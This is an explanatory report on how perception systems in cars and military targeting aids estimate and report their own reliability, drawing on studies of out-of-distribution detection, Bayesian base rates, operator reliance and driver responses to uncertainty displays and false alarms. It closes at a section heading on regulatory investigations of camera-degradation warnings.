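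*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably, though the conditions its proofs assume may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

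### The monitor itself needs monitoring

A monitor trained on fog and rain may fail in sleet. A second monitor could check the first, but neither would have correct answers to compare with, and adding a third would not change that.

Amoukou and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels once the system is in use. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, and use labelled data beforehand to choose a cut-off above which a predicted error counts as high. In use, the software raises an alarm if clearly more predictions exceed the cut-off than expected from the rate of high errors in the labelled data.

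The second model can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, because it only has to separate high errors from low ones. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, after the data had changed, it flagged 40% to 90% of the high errors, and usually less than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

The guarantee against too many false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with a low actual error but a high predicted error do not become more common than they were in the labelled data. Checking this assumption requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so it doesn't ensure that the monitor will notice a real drop in performance.

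Simple components and labelled tests can limit this problem, but adding more monitors can't solve it. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key feature of safety monitors because it makes them more reliable. An engineer can test a routine that counts white pixels much more thoroughly than they can test a neural network. To test the network, the carmaker needs people to label a sample of images from the new conditions.

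*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates how many labels such an audit needs for one related task, which is to guarantee coverage separately for each of *K* classes. The number grows in proportion to

*K* log *K* / *ε*²,

where *ε* is the permitted error, so halving the permitted error requires four times as many labels. Some changes are cheaper to measure. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but a random share of the labels changes. No check of the inputs could reveal this, but the classifier is now equally reliable everywhere, so an audit has to estimate only one number.

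### What a carmaker can promise

Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for groups of inputs that the developer names in advance, such as images taken at night or in rain. Their method measures the errors in each group, and if an input belongs to several groups, it uses the widest of their intervals. The groups must be few or simple enough for the amount of data. Separate guarantees for night and for rain don't provide one for rainy nights, which the developer would have to name as another group.

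A promise of this kind could be that, in fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 metres, a monitor catches at least 90% of the periods in which the detector misses more than 30% of pedestrians. By the formula that Patel and Jung apply to recordings, supporting this with 95% confidence takes 29 independent periods of such poor detection, and the monitor must raise an alarm in all of them. If it misses one, the number rises to 46. Testing five separate conditions would take at least 145 periods, and the test drives would have to resemble customers' drives.

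The car must also detect that it is in a condition the guarantee covers. If it fails to detect fog in 5% of these periods and the monitor misses 10% of them, the car as a whole still catches at least 85%, even if the two errors never coincide. In an untested condition, such as sleet at night, the car should report that it has no valid estimate of its performance, even if the monitor's output looks normal.

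## How a stated confidence about a target changes an operator's decision

A soldier watching a drone's video may see a box around a person with the label "hostile, 0.8". How likely the person is to be hostile depends on that figure, how common hostile people are in the area, and what the soldier can see without the label.

### The same output in two places

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine new evidence with what a person already knew. It is simplest in odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If *H* means that the target is hostile, *F* that it is friendly and *s* is the aid's output, then

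P(*H* | *s*) / P(*F* | *s*) = [P(*H*) / P(*F*)] × [P(*s* | *H*) / P(*s* | *F*)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate (the share of all targets that are hostile). The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the aid produces this output for a hostile target than for a friendly one.

Suppose a developer calibrated the aid on data in which half the targets were hostile. The prior odds were 1, and 80% of the targets with an output of 0.8 were hostile, which is odds of 4. The likelihood ratio of that output is therefore 4. A patrol then takes the aid to an area where one target in ten is hostile. The prior odds there are 1/9, the new odds are 4/9, and the probability is 4/13, or 0.31. Counting 1,000 targets in each place gives the same result:

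| | Calibration data | Patrol area |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets | 500 | 100 |
| Hostile targets with output 0.8 (40%) | 200 | 40 |
| Friendly targets | 500 | 900 |
| Friendly targets with output 0.8 (10%) | 50 | 90 |
| Hostile share of targets with output 0.8 | 80% | 31% |

In the patrol area, a target is 68% likely to be hostile when the aid outputs 0.95, and 80% likely when it outputs about 0.97. Software could correct the outputs if someone entered the base rate, which is the share of targets that are hostile, but commanders may know it only roughly. If that share is between 5% and 20%, an output of 0.8 could correspond to a probability anywhere from 17% to 50%.

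The calculation assumes that hostile and friendly targets look the same in both places and only their numbers differ, which is the label shift described earlier. Fog would probably change the likelihood ratio too.

The base rate matters just as much when a commander sets a confidence threshold in advance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Israel's use of Lavender, a system that helps recommend people to target, reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If a commander accepts a stated confidence of 0.8 from the aid in the example, the chance of error is 20% in one place and 69% in another.

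### Adding the operator's own view

The soldier may also notice something the aid did not use, such as the way the person moves between buildings. If this behaviour is three times as common among hostile people as among friendly ones, it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying 1/9 × 4 × 3 gives odds of 4/3 that the person is hostile, or a probability of 57%.

This is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once it is given whether the target is hostile. Suppose instead that the soldier's suspicion comes from a long, dark object in the person's hands, and that the aid's output comes from the same object. A soldier who counts it twice gets odds of 1/9 × 4 × 4 and a probability of 64%, when the correct figure is still 31%. In general, the ratio for the soldier's observation *o* has to be

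P(*o* | *s*, *H*) / P(*o* | *s*, *F*),

which takes the aid's output as already known. If the observation adds nothing to that output, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. An operator who sees only the video that the detector also receives is likely to share much of its evidence, and some of its errors.

A soldier can also count the base rate twice. One who knows the patrol area and sees the suspicious movement might already put the chance that the person is hostile at 25%, which includes the prior odds of 1/9. The aid's ratio of 4 raises this to 57%. If the soldier then multiplied the odds by 1/9 again because hostile people are rare there, they would arrive at 13%.

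A single probability also can't show why the aid is uncertain. An output of 0.5 may mean that the evidence conflicts, or that fog has left almost no evidence. A closer look could help much more in the second case. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, which concerns targets beyond the horizon, argues that an automated system must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the person deciding. The transferable belief model can do this because it allows belief in "hostile or friendly" without dividing it between the two.

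### When calibrated confidence fits badly with the operator's own

Few operators will multiply likelihood ratios in their heads. A simpler rule is to become more willing to act when either the aid's confidence or their own rises. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that this rule can fail even if the aid is perfectly calibrated and the operator's own confidence is a sensible guide.

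The smallest example has three levels of confidence for the aid and three for the operator. This version uses 600 targets, 100 in each combination that occurs, and sets the two probabilities that the proof leaves open to 20% and 80%. Each cell gives the share of its targets that are hostile.

| Operator's own confidence in "hostile" | Aid: 0.4 | Aid: 0.5 | Aid: 0.8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – | 20% |
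| Medium | 20% | 80% | – | 50% |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| All | 40% | 50% | 80% | |

The bottom row shows that the aid is calibrated. The last column shows that targets are more often hostile when the operator is more confident. But when the aid outputs 0.5, a target is 80% likely to be hostile if the operator is moderately confident and only 20% likely if the operator is very confident. This could happen if 0.5 is the aid's usual output for allied soldiers carrying captured rifles, whom the operator mistakes for the enemy.

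If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the three groups with 80% as hostile, which is right for 80% of targets. An operator who follows the simpler rule can't do this. Anyone who treats the 0.5 targets as hostile at medium confidence must also do so at high confidence, so the rule is right for at most 70%. (Using only the aid or only one's own judgement gives 60%, so even here the combination helps.)

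Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call people who follow the simpler rule rational, which is generous because someone who knew the whole table would do better by breaking the rule. Almost no operators know the table, and the result is most relevant to those who don't.

#### The condition for a good fit

The problem disappears if the aid's confidence is aligned with the operator's. Write *b* for the aid's confidence that a target is hostile and *h* for the operator's confidence before seeing *b*. Alignment is perfect if

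P(*H* | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(*H* | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

The condition requires that if both confidences are at least as high for one target as for another, the first target is at least as likely to be hostile. If this holds, some policy that follows the simpler rule is also the best possible. If it holds only approximately, the best policy that follows the rule may fall short of the best possible one, by at most an amount proportional to the size of the violations.

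A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the aid separately for each level of the operator's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the aid would then output 0.2 or 0.8 for each cell, and the operator could follow it. But the operator would have to enter a confidence before seeing the aid's, which takes time, and the developer would need enough labelled cases at each confidence level.

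Alignment could also make it easier to learn from experience. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), the measure is regret, the total benefit lost compared with the best policy over *T* decisions. If the operator has |𝓗| levels of confidence and the aid has |𝓑|, then for any way of learning there are situations in which the regret is at least of the order of

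√(|𝓗| × |𝓑| × *T*).

With perfect alignment, a simple method can keep it to the order of

√(|𝓗| × *T* × log *T*),

which no longer depends on the number of values the aid can output. With three levels for the operator and 100 for the aid, the learner has to find three thresholds instead of judging 300 combinations. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran the learning method on data from two experiments with people, assuming perfect alignment could still reduce regret when only a weaker form held.

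These results describe how an algorithm learns when it receives the correct answer after every decision, but a soldier who holds fire may never find out whether the person was hostile.

### Experiments that showed a confidence for each case

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in an existing dataset of 471 Americans who estimated when paintings were made, recognised cities in photographs, spotted sarcasm and used census data to judge whether people earned over $50,000. The participants stated their confidence, saw the aid's confidence for that case and could then revise their own. They had also been told that the aid was 80% accurate overall.

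Seeing the aid's confidence improved the participants' judgements in all four tasks. For the paintings, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.82, but the aid alone reached 0.87. People with the aid did better than the aid alone only in the task with the best alignment, recognising cities. In the census task, where the worst violation of the condition was 30 percentage points, they did no better than the aid. Whatever their initial confidence, the participants raised it more when the aid's confidence was higher, as the simpler rule predicts. Four tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence about the effect of alignment, and the researchers urge caution.

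*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Each point was worth 12 pence.

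The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw. In one group, if the pile contained more red cards than the AI's figure suggested, the game weighted the visible cards 4 to 1 towards black, and if it contained fewer, 4 to 1 towards red. Participants therefore tended to be less confident in red when red was more likely than the AI's figure implied. A second group had the opposite bias and a third had none. The largest violation of the condition was 20 percentage points in the first group, 10 in the second and 6 in the third.

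When their first guess was not the better colour, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the first group. This looks like a large effect, but the groups also saw different cards, and comparing only rounds with the same kind of first guess may not fully correct for that.

A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison. It saw cards chosen in the same way as the first group's, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated for each level of the participants' confidence. The worst violation fell from 20 to 12 points, and final guesses improved by only about 2 points. The evidence for that improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Better alignment therefore seems to help, but the gain from recalibration has so far been small, and it was measured in a card game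 without danger or time pressure.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means giving an aid's output more weight than its likelihood ratio justifies, and under-reliance means giving it less. Military researchers often call these misuse and disuse. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) give the examples of a pilot who trusts the autopilot too much and fails to intervene (misuse), and a drone operator who rejects a highly reliable automatic landing system and works through a long manual checklist instead (disuse).

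People can also die when operators trust a system too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the plane down.

A single wrong decision does not prove either fault. An operator who has no other evidence and follows an aid that is right 80% of the time will be wrong 20% of the time, but could not have done better. Simple error counts can therefore mislead, so researchers have to compare a person's decisions with the best policy for the evidence available.

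Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some students had help from an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. These figures were the aid's overall reliability, not its confidence about each slide. The probability of misuse (relying on the aid too much) was 0.27, and the probability of disuse (relying on it too little) was 0.13. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

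Whether this was too much reliance depends on how accurate the aid was. Suppose half the slides contain a soldier and a student working alone is right 75% of the time, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. An aid that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9. If their errors are independent, the student should follow this aid whenever they disagree, and would then repeat all its mistakes. An aid that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of only 1.5, so the student should follow it only when very unsure. More misuse than disuse is therefore worrying with the 60% aid but could be sensible with the 90% one.

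### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) avoided this problem in their work on an aid for telling friends from enemies. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their experiments for the Canadian defence research agency. The aid imitated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a target. A transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers the query. If no answer comes, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend with a broken transponder.

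The researchers measured how often participants fired at enemies and how often they fired at friends. They used these rates to calculate sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how much evidence the person requires before firing. They compared this bias with the bias that would be best given the mix of targets and the payoffs.

Suppose that 80% of the targets that give no answer are hostile, and that both errors are equally bad. Before participants weigh their own evidence, the odds that such a target is hostile are 4 to 1, so they should fire unless that evidence favours "friend" by more than 4 to 1. A participant who still fires when it favours "friend" by nearly 10 to 1 relies too much on the missing answer, and one who fires only when it favours "hostile" relies on the missing answer too little. If one error is worse than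 the other, the best limit shifts according to the cost rule for operating thresholds.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. They relied on it more if they trusted it more, but their trust did not match its accuracy well. When the researchers told them its true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. They were given one overall figure for the aid, without a separate confidence for each target.

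That figure depends on the base rate, just like a confidence for a single target. If 20% of friendly transponders fail and half the targets are friendly, 83% of the targets that give no answer are hostile. If nine targets in ten are friendly, only 36% of those that give no answer are hostile. Soldiers who are told the reliability measured on a training ground could therefore rely too much on the system in a place with more friends and civilians.

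A related experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson displayed the system's reliability to participants. They separated friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They relied on the system more appropriately when one display element combined the reliability with the identification than when two elements showed them separately. Of these experiments on targets, this one comes closest to showing a confidence next to each identification.

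#### Learning reliability from experience

Without a stated confidence, users have to estimate an aid's reliability from the errors they notice, which is difficult even for a careful person. Wilson and colleagues tested 22 US Army drone operators in a flight simulator with an aid that raised alerts for possible targets but gave no confidence. The operators had to check every alert, of which 10% were false for one group and 30% for the other. The researchers expected a clear difference in trust between the groups but did not find one.

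With so few operators, the experiment could have missed a real difference. But a small number of alerts also gives an operator little evidence of how reliable an aid is. In ten alerts, the better aid has about a 26% chance of producing two or more false ones, and the worse aid has about a 15% chance of producing at most one. The most tired operators distinguished between the two aids more than the others did, which is surprising and needs a larger test.

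A manufacturer could tell soldiers how reliable its automatic target detection is, if it were willing to release the figure. Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, that people are reluctant to disclose the reliability of such technology because the information is sensitive. The researchers therefore tried instead to tell designers how good an aid must be before it helps a soldier. The aids discussed in the article detect targets by computer vision, so their reliability is also likely to change with the weather.

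### Poor visibility and the expectation of a threat

An operator who can see little should rely more on the aid, provided that the aid still works. A live-fire study at Virginia Tech, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003), tested this with 12 military police soldiers. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid whose overall reliability was 100% or 60%.

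Both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the effect of one depended on the other. This fits Bayes' rule, since a soldier who can see clearly can correct some of the aid's errors. Neither had a significant effect on how many enemy targets the soldiers missed, but a study of 12 people can't rule one out. The aid did not slow the soldiers down enough to matter in practice.

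The goggles weakened only the soldier's sight, but fog would also degrade a camera-based detector. The operator would therefore need the aid most when its output had become less reliable. Whether to rely on it more would depend on whether the fog had impaired the operator's sight more than the detector.

Expectations also affect an operator's decision. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, without an aid, and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. Before some rounds, they read that there was a general threat. In those rounds they reported more hostile soldiers, but they were not significantly better at identifying the ones who really were hostile. They also mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies slightly more often, though this effect was marginal.

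When the base rate of hostile targets is higher, soldiers are right to require less evidence before judging a target hostile. But a briefing can mislead them by raising their expectations when the base rate has not changed. If an aid's stated confidence already accounts for the threat in an area, a soldier who has been briefed on that threat may count it twice.

### Cadets and civilians

The most recent of these studies compares future officers with civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

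Each participant classified ten aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, using the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told only whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and were given no confidence for each aircraft or figure for overall reliability.

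The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to the AI's correct answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

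The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, experience with AI, attitudes to it and results in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to over-reliance and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The second conclusion is doubtful. The advice was correct in about half the rounds, so under-reliance in 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct recommendations. The calculation seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. It covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. The last row therefore can't be read as a rate of under-reliance.

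The difference in how often cadets and civilians followed wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who are close to guessing have good reason to accept advice. The analysis adjusts for practice results, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more familiar.

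Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible given the description, but it brought no benefit in this experiment because the researchers had randomised the advice, and both kinds of adviser were wrong about half the time. The true likelihood ratio of every recommendation was therefore about 1, and participants could have learned this only by checking the advice against the aircraft.

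## How drivers respond when a car shows its uncertainty

A driver who learns that the car's sensing has become worse can carry on reading, watch the road or take the wheel, which is a simpler choice than a soldier faces when judging a target. A display can help by showing the car's uncertainty before anything goes wrong. In most simulator experiments, drivers with such a display were better prepared to take over. However, the display in the best-known experiments was always right, and a real monitor would not be.

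### Trust that follows what the car can do

A driver's trust is calibrated when it matches what the car can do, while a detector's confidence scores are calibrated when they match the share of detections that are correct. Either can be calibrated without the other. A driver who never sees the scores may trust a well-calibrated detector far too much in fog. Another driver may have learned that the scores are too high in rain, and so trust the car about the right amount even though the scores are poorly calibrated.

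*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) uses three terms that Lee and See introduced in 2004. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so a driver's trust has no resolution if it is the same on a clear day and in fog. Specificity is how well trust distinguishes between parts of the system. It is low in a driver who stops using a reliable cruise control because the lane keeping once drifted.

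A driver's trust is harder to check than a vision system's confidence score. Kunze and colleagues asked drivers what percentage they trusted the car to drive safely, but there is no frequency a tester could count to check an answer of 70%. Such an experiment can show that trust falls when the car gets worse, but not whether it falls by the right amount, so it measures what Lee and See call resolution better than what they call calibration.

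Drivers of Level 2 cars are supposed to watch the road throughout, but the UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of research on these cars, links inappropriate trust to reduced attention and slower responses.

### Experiments with a display that was always right

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a schematic face that looked uncertain and appeared on the dashboard in unclear situations. Drivers who saw it kept a longer time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit an obstacle if nothing changed. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) report in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* that these drivers' trust in the automation also rose.

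Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated drive through snow. Some saw a continuous display of seven bars showing how well the car could cope. These drivers trusted the car less and spent more time on things other than driving, yet they took over faster when they had to. The two studies' findings on trust do not necessarily conflict. A good display should raise trust when the car can cope and lower it when it can't, so average trust could rise or fall.

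Kunze and colleagues tested whether drivers respond to several levels of uncertainty. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 metres to 91. One group saw a stylised heartbeat on the dashboard, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The other group saw neither signal.

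At the end, the car approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have crashed. Another vehicle was passing on the right, so drivers had to know what was beside them as well as in front.

| Average after the takeover request | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
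| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The gain in time to collision in the first row is better supported, but the estimate is imprecise. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

The display probably helped by preparing drivers for the request. When the request came, the stopped vehicle was seven seconds away, which is 219 metres at 70 mph, and drivers could see only 91 metres ahead. Those with the heartbeat display had already shifted their attention to the road. The share of time they spent looking at it was 22 percentage points higher in the last 40 seconds, when the fog was thickest, than in the previous 40. They also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly in an earlier test, in which the simulation froze without notice.

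Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen, but neither their trust nor their attention changed significantly with it. This suggests that drivers don't infer from poor visibility that the car is having trouble too.

The heartbeat also had costs. Drivers reported more effort, and several disliked having to keep checking the display, which took up about 12% of their time before the request. They completed fewer searches than the other group even when the heartbeat was at its lowest. (Their own heart rates did not follow the one on the screen.)

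In all three experiments, the researchers set the displayed uncertainty, and it was always correct. The heartbeat followed the programmed visibility exactly and was at its maximum when the only failure occurred. The results therefore show what drivers can do with a perfect report, but not how they would respond to a monitor that misses failures and raises false alarms.

### Continuous displays, single warnings and peripheral cues

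A continuous display of the automation's reliability gives drivers time to prepare but requires them to look at it, while a single warning needs no attention until it sounds but then leaves only seconds to respond. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared a continuous display with a takeover request six seconds before a failure in a simulator. Both helped compared with no display. When there were signs outside the car that a failure was coming, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the continuous display. A likely reason is that the display prompted them to look for those signs.

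Gerber and colleagues tested 215 people and found that a continuous display can also have no effect. Participants watched short documentaries on a head-up display during a 14-minute automated drive. One group saw only the videos. A second group also saw coloured bars beside the video that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. A third group lost the picture at high uncertainty and got a message to check the environment. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions. The last column of the table leaves out the periods of high uncertainty, so it covers only times when everyone's video was playing.

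| Group | Time looking at the video display | Of this, at low or medium uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not make people watch the road more. People watched it less, but the difference was not significant. The interruptions did make people watch the road more. About four-fifths of the reduction in time spent looking away from the road came while the video was playing, so the effect was not only due to removing the picture. After an interruption, people kept glancing at the road of their own accord. They also rated the system as no less usable and remembered about as much of the videos.

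The results may differ from those of the heartbeat study because people find it hard to leave an entertaining video when the display only suggests it. The way the uncertainty was determined may also explain the difference. Gerber and colleagues had 18 experts rate a recorded drive, and the ratings rose in busy traffic, which the car then handled without trouble, so participants might reasonably have learned to ignore the display. The study measured where people looked but not how well they took over, so it is still an inference that interruptions improve safety.

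Peripheral cues can report uncertainty continuously without requiring drivers to check constantly. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, combined a strip of lights with seat vibration, both of which drivers can notice while looking at something else. This combination required fewer monitoring glances and less effort than the heartbeat display, and kept the benefits for trust and driving.

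In a preliminary test of the light strip, 25 people rated each kind of change from 1 to 7 for how logically it conveyed the car's ability to drive safely and for how annoying it was. Changing the colour from blue to red scored 5.3 for logic and 2.2 for annoyance. Pulsing light was nearly as logical, at 5.2, but much more annoying, at 4.6, so it suits only urgent messages. People could most easily tell the levels apart when a different part of the strip lit up, but they saw little logic in it. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018), 46 people sorted markings drawn over a road scene by urgency, and colour also did best.

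More information can also slow a driver down. Peintner, Manger and Riener (2025), in *Increasing system transparency through confidence information in cooperative, automated driving*, studied a car that shares decisions with its driver. Participants tended to take longer to choose when they saw the car's decision and its confidence. Seeing the decision made their choices more accurate, but they rated the basic display, which showed neither, higher for trust and usability. The extra time might be worthwhile when a driver is planning to overtake, but not in the seven seconds after a takeover request.

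In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen found that drivers adjusted their trust better when an augmented reality display showed what the car could sense, but the display had no major safety benefit.

### Why most warnings from a good monitor can be false

Suppose a car's sensing is degraded in 1% of the minutes it drives. A monitor catches 95% of these minutes and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others, which would be better than most of the monitors described earlier. In 10,000 minutes, or about a week of continuous driving, the driver gets these warnings:

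| Sensing | Minutes | Minutes with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 9,900 | 198 |
| Together | 10,000 | 293 |

The driver gets a warning every 34 minutes on average, but only 95 of the 293 warnings, or 32%, are true. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to hostile targets, with degraded minutes in their place.

Catching more failures would hardly help. Even if a monitor caught all 100 degraded minutes, only 34% of its warnings would be true. Reducing false alarms from 2% to 0.2% of normal minutes would raise that share to 83%, while a rate of 5%, as in the tests of Rahman and colleagues' monitor, would lower it to 16%. Bad weather can raise the share about as much as a better monitor can. In a month when 10% of minutes are degraded, 84% of the original monitor's warnings would be true. A driver who learns in summer that the warnings are usually false could therefore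 be badly wrong to assume the same in November.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the driver has to do when warned. At that rate, there are about two false alarms for every true one. If the driver only has to look up for three seconds, this means about six seconds of unnecessary looking per true warning, which is a small burden for being ready. If the driver has to brake or take the wheel each time, the false alarms would be much harder to accept. This favours a mild first warning, with a takeover request only when the evidence is stronger.

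Drivers may not make this calculation, however. If they responded to warnings only as often as the warnings turned out to be true, they would act on 32% of the 95 true ones. They would then respond in 31 of the 100 degraded minutes, although the monitor detected 95.

### How drivers respond to reports that are sometimes wrong

*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) tested how drivers respond to warnings that are often not followed by a failure. The 34 volunteers drove for 32 minutes on a simulated motorway with 16 stretches where the car might lose track of its lane. A notice of reduced confidence told them to be especially vigilant. For some drivers, a real failure followed every notice, and for others a failure followed only a few. The researchers also varied whether drivers could see why the car began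 to drift, and whether it drifted towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder.

When few notices came true and the cause was hard to see, drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later. Fewer drivers responded late when every notice came true. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn from false alarms to ignore true ones. Yet drivers judged the notices useful and acceptable whether or not they were reliable, so a carmaker can't infer from customer satisfaction that people still act on its warnings.

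The evidence is only suggestive, because the study divided its participants into eight groups (three factors with two levels each) of about four people. The simulated drive also had a possible failure every two minutes. If warnings came only once every 34 minutes, drivers might take longer to learn to ignore false alarms, or might forget what the warning means.

In a smaller experiment, *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts found similar results when they showed 20 drivers the car's confidence. Drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the car more, when its confidence matched its reliability. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* found that how information is given can also matter. Drivers obeyed fewer takeover requests when a voice assistant's information was 67% accurate instead of 100%, but only if the assistant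 waited for them to ask for the reason. If it gave the reason immediately, accuracy did not affect how often they complied. That could be a drawback, since drivers who comply regardless of accuracy may also follow requests that are wrong.

Wrong reports can also reduce trust in a car that drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) gave people explanations of an automated car's behaviour, some of which contained errors. Participants rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. A false degradation warning might also lower a driver's trust, and a driver who switched the system off because of it would also lose the true warnings.

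#### When no warning appears

A monitor's misses cause the opposite problem. In the example, 9,707 minutes pass without a warning, and the sensing is degraded in only five of them. That is 0.05%, about one-twentieth of the overall rate of 1%, so a driver has good reason to relax when the display shows no problem. But in those five minutes, the driver is less prepared than they would be without a display. The drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study spent more time on other things and still took over faster, which was safe because their display never missed a failure.

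In the simulator study *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li (2025) found that a more reliable driving system increased trust but reduced drivers' awareness of the situation. Drivers trusted the system more in trials with a false alarm than in trials with a miss, but they were more aware and completed the task more often in trials with a miss. A carmaker that set its alarm threshold to maximise trust could therefore make drivers less attentive.

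Testing this properly would require drives in which the display shows low uncertainty while the sensing is failing. With the monitor in the example, a driver would encounter such a minute about once every 33 hours of driving. A half-hour simulator study therefore has to stage one, ideally after participants have driven with the display long enough to rely on it.

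## Degradation warnings in cars on the road, and what the rules require

Since 2021, Tesla's cars have had software meant to detect when their cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in poor visibility since 2024. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only just before impact. Regulators elsewhere require some cars to monitor their own sensing, but they rarely specify how reliable that monitoring must be.

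### How the investigation began

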